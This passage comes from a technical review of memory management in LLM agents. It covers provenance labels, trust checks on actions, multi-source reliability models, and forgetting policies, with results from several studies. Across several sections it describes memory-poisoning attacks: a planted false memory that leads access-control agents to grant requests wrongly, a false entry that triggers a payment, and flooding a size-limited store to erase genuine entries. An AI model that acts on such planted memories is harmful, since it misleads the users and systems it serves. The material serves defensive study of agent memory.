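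Removing poisoned memories can also damage harmless ones. In *MemSecBench* (2026), which tests agents after poisoning, 86.3% of cases passed the check that the planted content was gone, but only 62.5% passed the check that harmless memories had survived. *memorywire* (2026), which presents a shared format for memory operations, found in its own benchmark that a record of each entry's source was the most effective aid to recovery. But no automatic method that spared good entries could remove a bad instruction from an otherwise legitimate entry, so *memorywire* leaves such entries for a person to review.

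### Does a label help the reader?

The simplest use of provenance is to tell an agent where an entry came from. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, reported a test in which warning an agent that another agent had written the stored context cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. It called this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". The figures come from Argha's *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, the abstract of a talk by an engineer at Arcade.dev. The abstract doesn't name the models, give the number of trials or define the contamination, and it describes some classes of attack as unsolved. A warning can evidently help, but the size of the effect may differ for other agents.

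A more detailed experiment found that a source's name has little effect on models. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave an access-control agent a false memory that someone called Alice was an administrator. The table shows how often the agent wrongly granted Alice's requests for each wording of the memory. The 81% ceiling comes from the mix of requests, so only the differences between rows matter.

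| Wording of the false memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement, falsely attributed to an official system | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

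The agents responded to how certain the claim sounded, and attributing it to an ordinary user made a clear difference only for Haiku. Not every hedge worked. Four of the five models treated a claim with "reportedly" in it just like a flat statement, while GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tried, almost always discounted it.

Memory systems tend to remove these hedges. Mem0 and LangMem both recorded a casual remark about Alice's promotion as fact in all five phrasings tested. Adding an "unverified" tag to Mem0's rewritten entry lowered wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the system to keep the speaker's uncertainty worked better, reducing wrong grants from 45% to 10% in a separate test. A stern instruction to distrust the memory stopped all wrong grants, but the agent then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was right.

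Adding a second source restored correct decisions. When the agent could check Alice's clearance in a reliable directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time. This suggests that a source label is more useful for choosing between two claims than for judging one alone.

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on competing claims from sources with names such as "authoritative source". When these names were replaced with neutral letters, the ordinary methods scored 8 to 15 percentage points lower, so the names had been helping. This was an easy case, because real labels rarely indicate which source to believe.

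LatticeMind itself lost only 2 points. It stores each claim with its evidence, time and status (proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded), and it keeps the losing claims. With the source names hidden, it answered 97% of 75 questions correctly, compared with 63% for a single model that read all the evidence and 61% for a majority vote. It did this without informative source names, so the result is better evidence for explicitly comparing conflicting claims than for source labels.

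The stored evidence helps answer questions about where a fact came from. In invented histories of software projects, a version of LatticeMind scored 81% on such questions, compared with 61% for a summary updated step by step and 0% for one written in a single pass. But on histories based on two real sets of software changes, the single-pass summary did better overall, 61% against 51%.

### Rules that don't depend on the model's attention

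Software outside the model can enforce a rule even when the model ignores the label. Xu and colleagues assign every action a required level of trust. Reading requires only external support, navigation requires user history, and purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require the user's confirmation. Before the agent acts, the software finds the entries that support the action's details, such as the recipient or the account, and checks whether the lowest trust level among them meets the requirement. Paying the deposit at Marlow's is a purchase, and entry 7 has only external trust, so the software would refuse or ask Dana to confirm.

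In one set of tests, with memories written by Llama 3 8B, every attack succeeded when the agent had no protection, and adding readable notes about the entries' sources did not stop any of them. Checking actions without reliable records stopped the attacks but also blocked every legitimate action. With both the records and the check, no attack succeeded and every legitimate action went through.

The rule almost guarantees this perfect score, because none of the attacks had a recorded confirmation and all of the legitimate actions did. The tests show that the software applies the rule correctly, but they don't measure how often a user would have to confirm something. Under this policy, Dana's own history can't authorise a payment, so Dana would have to approve even routine ones. Someone who approves ten payments a week may stop checking them, and Xu and colleagues did not measure this effect.

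Missing records also make the agent less useful. When 20% of the provenance fields were missing, the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. Retrieval interference also blocks legitimate actions. With 20 decoy entries in the store and ten entries retrieved, only 79.4% of legitimate actions went through, because the search sometimes missed the entry that held the confirmation. Retrieving 20 entries raised this to 99.0%. The protection also depends on the records being genuine, since forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through.

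The check applies only to actions, so it doesn't change what the assistant believes. If Dana asks where the dinner is, the assistant can still answer "Marlow's", because reading an entry requires only external trust.

### When a trusted source is wrong

A provenance record identifies who supplied an entry, but it can't establish that the entry is true. Dana personally told the assistant about the job at Northgate Bank, so that entry has a good source, but it is now wrong. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent's store became 99% false without any attacker. After the first step, the agent itself wrote every false record, based on what it had read. A source field would show the same trusted author for all of them, though parent links could help trace them once someone had found the first mistake.

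Reliability also varies with the question. A person's calendar may be accurate about meetings but optimistic about exercise. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, simulated 480 people, each with a profile, a planner, self-reports, an activity log and device data that distort the truth in different ways. Their best methods learn how often each source gives each answer when the truth is known, then combine the sources:

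P(v | reports) ∝ P(v) × P(r₁ | v) × P(r₂ | v) × …

where v is a possible answer and rᵢ is what source i reports. Suppose Dana exercises either often or rarely, with equal odds. The planner and Dana's own account both indicate "often", while a watch indicates "rarely". If Dana really exercises often, the chances of these three reports are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.162. If Dana rarely exercises, they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.384. "Rarely" is therefore more likely, at 70%, although two of the three sources disagree.

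| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | About 69% |
| Best prompted language model | 70.0% |
| Best single source for each question | 77.3% |
| Learned reliability of every source | 80.3% |

Telling the language models how each source tends to distort information added only 0.8 to 5.9 points. When allowed to decline, the learned method answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. The language models rarely declined.

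The comparison favours the learned method, which trained on simulated people whose true behaviour the researchers had generated. Dana's assistant has no such set of correct answers to train on. It could learn from Dana's corrections, but it would need many for each source and kind of question to estimate these probabilities.

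## Which entries should an agent forget, and does forgetting help?

Nobody checks most of the entries in a large store, so corrections and source records deal with only some of the bad ones. A forgetting policy is a general rule that determines which entries the agent deletes, demotes in the search results or archives, and when.

### Expiry dates and decay

The simplest rule is an expiry date. When GitHub (2026) launched a memory for Copilot, its coding assistant, entries expired after 28 days "to prevent stale information". GitHub's documentation describes a milder rule that deletes an entry only if it goes unused for 28 days. The timer may restart when Copilot successfully checks an entry and uses it.

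Decay lowers an entry's score gradually. An early version comes from Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, who wanted a chatbot companion to forget somewhat as people do:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is the strength of the memory, t is the time since the last recall, and S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to zero. If t is in days, an entry the chatbot has never recalled drops to 5% after three days, while one recalled three times is still at 47% three days after the last recall. The authors call the model "exploratory and highly simplified".

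*Generative Agents* (2023), which describes simulated characters living in a game world, used decay to rank memories without deleting them:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the character last retrieved it, so the score halves in just under six game days. A language model rates the memory's importance, and relevance measures how closely the memory relates to the present situation. An old memory can still rank first if it is relevant enough.

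A Microsoft team uses a slower decay. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, give each new entry an importance I₀, which then falls as

I(t) = I₀ × e^(−0.001t)

where t is in hours. The half-life is ln 2 / 0.001, or 693 hours, which is about 29 days. Suppose Dana mentioned a drug allergy 60 days ago and chose soup for lunch yesterday. The allergy keeps 24% of its original score and the soup 98%. If the store has room for only one of them, the allergy survives only if its original score was more than four times as high.

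The ratio between these two scores never changes, because both shrink at the same rate. But lunches recorded later can outscore the allergy because their scores have had less time to shrink. After a year, the allergy would outrank the previous day's lunch only if its original score were over 6,000 times as high, which is impossible on a scale of one to ten.

### Making room at a size limit

Other policies delete an entry only when the store is full. They can remove the oldest entry (first in, first out, or FIFO), the one the agent has gone longest without retrieving (least recently used, or LRU), or the one it has retrieved least often (least frequently used, or LFU). Programmers have long used these rules to manage computer memory.

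*When Classic Cache Policies Fail* (Sun, Cao and Lam, 2026) tested these policies on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations. The table gives F1 scores for two size limits. SOLAR, the paper's own policy, adds an entry only after enough poor answers have accumulated and learns from user feedback which entries are useful.

| Policy | Limit of 10 entries | Limit of 100 entries |
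|---|---|---|
| No limit (for comparison) | 0.352 | 0.357 |
| FIFO | 0.233 | 0.334 |
| LRU | 0.235 | 0.328 |
| LFU | 0.222 | 0.311 |
| SOLAR | 0.286 | 0.306 |

Every policy did worse than keeping everything. LRU and LFU generally did no better than FIFO, although they use more information. Sun and colleagues explain that an entry can go unused for a long time because its topic hasn't come up again, and LRU deletes it just before it would have been useful. LFU favours entries about the earliest topics because they have had the most time to be retrieved. FIFO was tested artificially with room for 10 entries and topics that recurred in a fixed order. With 10 topics, the agent found a useful entry 90% of the time. With 15, it never did, because each new entry replaced one it would soon need.

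Results from another artificial test do support limiting the store's size. As a store grew from 50 entries to 1,000, the share of queries that found a useful entry rose from 6.7% to 20.1%, but it fell to 9.0% at 5,000. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to near-duplicates that crowd the search results. The LoCoMo conversations average only about 200 steps each, so their stores may have been too small for this problem to matter. The best size would also differ for other data.

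In *Learning What Not to Forget*, Lia and Mazumder (2026) tested whether age predicts what an agent will need. They scored each rule by how often it ranks a conversation turn that a later question needs above one that no question needs, so 0.5 is chance. Preferring recent turns scored 0.527 on LongMemEval and 0.478 on LoCoMo, as did MemoryBank's decay. A small trained model that uses simple features of each turn, but not the questions, scored 0.708 and 0.829.

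They also trimmed the working history of agents doing AppWorld tasks. Dropping the oldest steps lowered the success rate from 44.0% to 34.5%, while dropping the steps that the trained model rated lowest reduced it only to 41.1%. Compared with keeping the full history, using the trained model raised success from 57.9% to 73.7% on easy tasks but lowered it from 31.7% to 14.3% on hard ones. So forgetting may remove distractions from simple tasks but lose details that complicated ones need.

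### Combining several signals

A scored policy adds up several features of an entry and deletes those with the lowest totals. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, use

score = 0.35 × recency of use + 0.25 × frequency of use + 0.20 × connections + 0.20 × newness

for a store in which entries about people, places and events link to one another. They delete everything that scores below 0.10. Applied once to a store of 27,021 entries, the rule removed 9.8% of them. F1 on LongMemEval hardly moved (0.292 before, 0.293 after), and the share of answers that a judge model accepted fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a drop that could be chance. The policy did little harm, but it didn't improve the answers either.

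Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, asks when the choice of policy matters at all. Reddy's system, TraceRetain, keeps 50 records of past tasks and scores each one as

s = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The features φ include whether the recorded attempt succeeded, how old the record is, how often the agent has retrieved it, how specific it is, how much it duplicates other records and how well later tasks went when the agent used it. Reddy set the weights by hand in one version, while a search program learned them in the other by trying combinations on 20 tasks.

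The agent, running on GPT-5 mini, did 100 household tasks in ALFWorld and retrieved five records at a time. In the noisy condition, Reddy added three artificial records after each genuine one, with the same task description but a failed attempt, so 75% of all records were distractors. Precision@5 is the share of retrieved records that describe a successful attempt at the same or a closely related task. The table compares the two conditions on the same sequence of tasks.

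| Policy | Tasks solved, clean → noisy | Precision@5, clean → noisy | Records at the end, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 88 → 88 | 0% → 0% | 0 |
| Keep everything | 99 → 95 | 20.2% → 12.4% | 400 |
| Delete the oldest | 97 → 94 | 15.8% → 3.8% | 50 |
| TraceRetain, set weights | 99 → 96 | 16.1% → 15.4% | 50 |
| TraceRetain, learned weights | 97 → 97 | 16.9% → 16.6% | 50 |

On the clean tasks, having a memory clearly helped, but the results did not distinguish between the policies for managing it. The agent solved 96 tasks with each of LRU, a decay rule and random deletion. A run of 200 tasks was also inconclusive: the agent solved 192 with the unlimited store, 192 with the learned policy and 190 with FIFO. The main benefit of limiting the store was that it stayed smaller while the success rate stayed about the same.

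With distractors, the learned policy kept its precision, while the unlimited store's precision fell by almost two-fifths. The records retrieved from the unlimited store were more similar to the task on average (0.87 against 0.82) because the failed attempts shared the task's description. FIFO did worst because only 12 or 13 of its latest 50 records were genuine. But the differences in tasks solved were small enough to be due to chance, and precision is an imperfect guide to success. On 50 new tasks without distractors, the unlimited store had the highest precision, 45.2%, yet the agent solved 47 tasks with it and 48 or 49 with the limited stores.

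Reddy acknowledges that the noisy test favours TraceRetain. TraceRetain's score rewards success, and every distractor in the test is a failed attempt. An agent that never stored failed attempts would have kept out all the distractors. The test therefore supports filtering by outcome more than forgetting in general. Xiong and colleagues found such filtering useful both before and after storage. Reddy's noisy test also used only one sequence of tasks.

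### Slower decay for important entries

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, let the rate of decay depend on importance:

v(t) = v(0) × exp(−λ × t^β), with λ = 0.1 × e^(−μI)

Here v is the strength of an entry, t its age in days, and I its importance, which combines relevance to the recent conversation, frequency of use and recency. The constant μ sets how much importance slows the decay. Important entries go into a long-term layer where β is 0.8, and the rest into a short-term layer where β is 1.2. When I is zero, the half-lives are 11.25 and 5.02 days, respectively. Retrieving an entry strengthens it. The system deletes entries that become too weak or go unused for too long.

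Wei and colleagues compared FadeMem with fixed-length context windows, LangChain's memory, Mem0 and MemGPT, which moves text between the context window and outside storage. After 30 days of simulated use, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts, such as the user's preferences and constraints, using 55% of the storage. Mem0 was next, retaining 78.4% with 100% of the storage. On LoCoMo questions that need several facts, FadeMem scored an F1 of 29.43 out of 100, and Mem0 scored 28.37.

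These comparisons don't show that decay caused the improvement, because FadeMem also uses a language model to merge related entries and resolve contradictions. Without merging, its score on those LoCoMo questions fell to 13.63, less than half of Mem0's. It fell to 22.88 without conflict resolution and to 19.45 without the two layers. No reported version keeps all of these parts and switches off only the decay, so merging may also account for much of the storage saving. FadeMem also loses 18% of critical facts in a month, which makes it poorly suited to storing information such as a user's allergies.

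### Removing entries that compete

Kerestecioglu and colleagues also target interference itself. Each entry i gets an interference score

interference(i) = Σⱼ wⱼ × similarity(i, j)

summed over the entries that resemble it. The weight is 0.6 for newer entries and 0.4 for older ones. The system forgets entries that combine high interference with low value. If the entries about Northgate Bank and Helios Energy have a similarity of 0.9, Northgate scores 0.54 and Helios 0.36, so the rule prefers to forget the old job.

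The rule can also select the wrong entry to forget. If Dana mentions food in ten later conversations, and each note from them has a similarity of 0.6 to the peanut entry, that entry's interference score reaches 3.6. The agent would then forget it unless its value was high.

The team tested the design on 120,000 events from the public record of bugs and requests for VSCode, a code editor, and compared it with keeping everything. Retention precision, which reflects whether later activity referred to the kept events, rose from 75.4% to 97.2%, while the store shrank by 58%. But precision doesn't count useful events that the system deleted. If precision means the share of kept events that later activity needed, then about 75 of every 100 events were needed and only 41 of those were kept. Some of the deleted ones were presumably duplicates whose content remained elsewhere. The team credits most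 of the improvement to removing duplicates, so the test provides little evidence about the interference score.

On LongMemEval with histories of 475 sessions, an ordinary similarity search over all the messages answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The new design answered 70.1% correctly when it could keep 200,000 tokens, 65.6% with 115,000 and only 38.8% with 25,000. It also gave the model answering the questions up to 35 entries, compared with ten from the ordinary search. Removing duplicates was fairly safe, but merging clusters of messages into summaries cut accuracy from 78.4% to 48.4% on shorter histories.

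### Why age is a poor guide to falsehood

If facts changed at random at a constant rate h, the chance that an entry is still true after time t would be e^(−ht), and exponential decay would be a sensible way to estimate it. But h differs enormously between kinds of fact. It is zero for a birthplace, which never changes, and high for a table reservation, which is out of date the next morning. If half of all jobs last at least four years, an entry about a job is still 97% likely to be true after 60 days, but the Microsoft team's rule cuts its score to 24% by then.

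Mistakes don't follow this pattern, because an entry that misreports Dana's diet is false from the start, and so is a planted entry.

The time since someone last confirmed an entry is more informative than its age. Copilot can restart an entry's timer after checking the entry against the code, and a successful check is evidence that the entry still holds. MemoryBank restarts the timer after any recall, even if nobody has checked that the entry is still true. The stale entry about Northgate Bank therefore becomes stronger each time a question about Dana's employer retrieves it.

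Discounting old evidence can still help when an agent judges what works. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tested this on an agent that chooses how to use its memory based on logged results. Success on ALFWorld was 96.0% with a slight discount on older results (a factor of 0.998) and 88.7% with none. Stronger discounts, with factors of 0.990 and 0.980, gave 87.3% and 90.0%. The results don't rise and fall smoothly with the discount, so some of the differences may be noise.

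### Deleting, demoting or archiving

Mistakenly deleting an entry usually does more harm than mistakenly keeping one. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested a program that deletes entries labelled as superseded or expired, and varied how many of the labels were wrong. With perfect labels, deletion raised the accuracy of three models by 19 to 23 percentage points. With about half of the labels wrong, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Deletion broke even when 67% to 76% of the labels were right, depending on the model.

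Vinayaka then tested the two kinds of error separately, using Claude Haiku 4.5. When the program wrongly kept stale entries at an error rate of 20%, the score was still 18.0 points higher than with no deletion. When it wrongly deleted current entries at the same rate, the score was only 4.7 points higher. At an error rate of 40%, keeping stale entries left the score 10.7 points higher than with no deletion, and deleting current entries left it 3.3 points lower.

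An archive, like invalidation, makes such mistakes reversible. The system in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) keeps every original record and hides superseded facts only when answering a question about the present. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it correctly answered 93.6% of LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, compared with 60.3% when it left the old facts visible. So an agent can benefit greatly from forgetting without deleting anything. But a model rereads the available history for each question, and the LongMemEval test supplied only the relevant sessions. With years of records, the method may be slow and expensive, and the usual interference would also affect the search for relevant sessions.

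Hiding or demoting entries also doesn't protect the current answer from a wrong label. In one of Vinayaka's tests, where 61% of the labels were right, deleting entries based on those labels lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 9.8 points. Keeping every entry but showing the labels lowered it by 11.8 points. Vinayaka recommends testing deletion on similar data before using it, and otherwise keeping the entries without labels.

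An agent can also miss rare but vital entries when they are archived. When Dana's assistant books a restaurant, the main search may return several notes about food, but nothing in them will prompt it to look for an archived allergy. The agent then behaves as if it had deleted the entry. A developer should exempt such entries from decay and have the agent look them up by name before any task that involves food or medicine.

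A size limit also lets new entries push out genuine ones. Under FIFO, anyone who can add 50 entries to a store of 50 can erase everything in it, including entries that would have contradicted a planted one. An agent could do the same by accident if it saved many trivial notes in a busy week. Separate limits for each source would keep one source from pushing out another's entries, as long as the store records sources reliably.

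Deletion also destroys evidence. If the assistant pays a deposit because of a false entry and a routine clean-up then deletes that entry, nobody can trace the payment back to it. Kerestecioglu and colleagues reduce old entries in stages, from the full record to a summary, then a gist, and finally a "tombstone", which records only that a memory existed. An auditor who finds a tombstone can tell that something is missing, but not why the assistant paid the deposit.

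Keeping everything takes little storage. The store that Rusu and colleagues built from 500 chat histories took up 441 megabytes, and their forgetting rule saved 42. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), many systems avoid deletion when storage is cheap. The larger problems are a more crowded search and the risk of exposing personal information. Alqithami (2025) notes in *Forgetful but Faithful* that Europe's data protection law gives people a right to have such information erased. Archiving or invalidating an entry doesn't erase it.

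Even deleting an entry may not make an agent forget the information in it. *MemCut* (2026) tested deletion on 456 invented secrets that a reader could also infer from other messages. After the message that disclosed each secret and ten related messages were deleted, models could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets from what remained.

### Matching the policy to the problem

| Problem | Policy that addresses it | Main weakness |
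|---|---|---|
| A fact with a known end, such as a hotel booking | An expiry date for that entry | The agent has to know the date |
| A fact that a newer one has replaced | Overwriting, or hiding the old version | The program may match the wrong entries |
| A failed or mistaken attempt | Filtering by outcome, or deletion by track record | It needs a reliable judge of success |
| Near-duplicates | Removing copies, or an interference score | It can remove the version that matters |
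| A planted entry | Removal by source, with everything derived from it | Someone has to detect it first |
| Many true but unneeded entries | Demotion or an archive | The agent may not look there when it should |

Policies based on use are a particularly poor defence against planted entries. If an attacker words an entry so that the search retrieves it often, LRU and LFU would keep it, and MemoryBank would strengthen it with every recall. A fixed 28-day expiry would end the attack, unless the agent had copied the instruction into newer entries by then.
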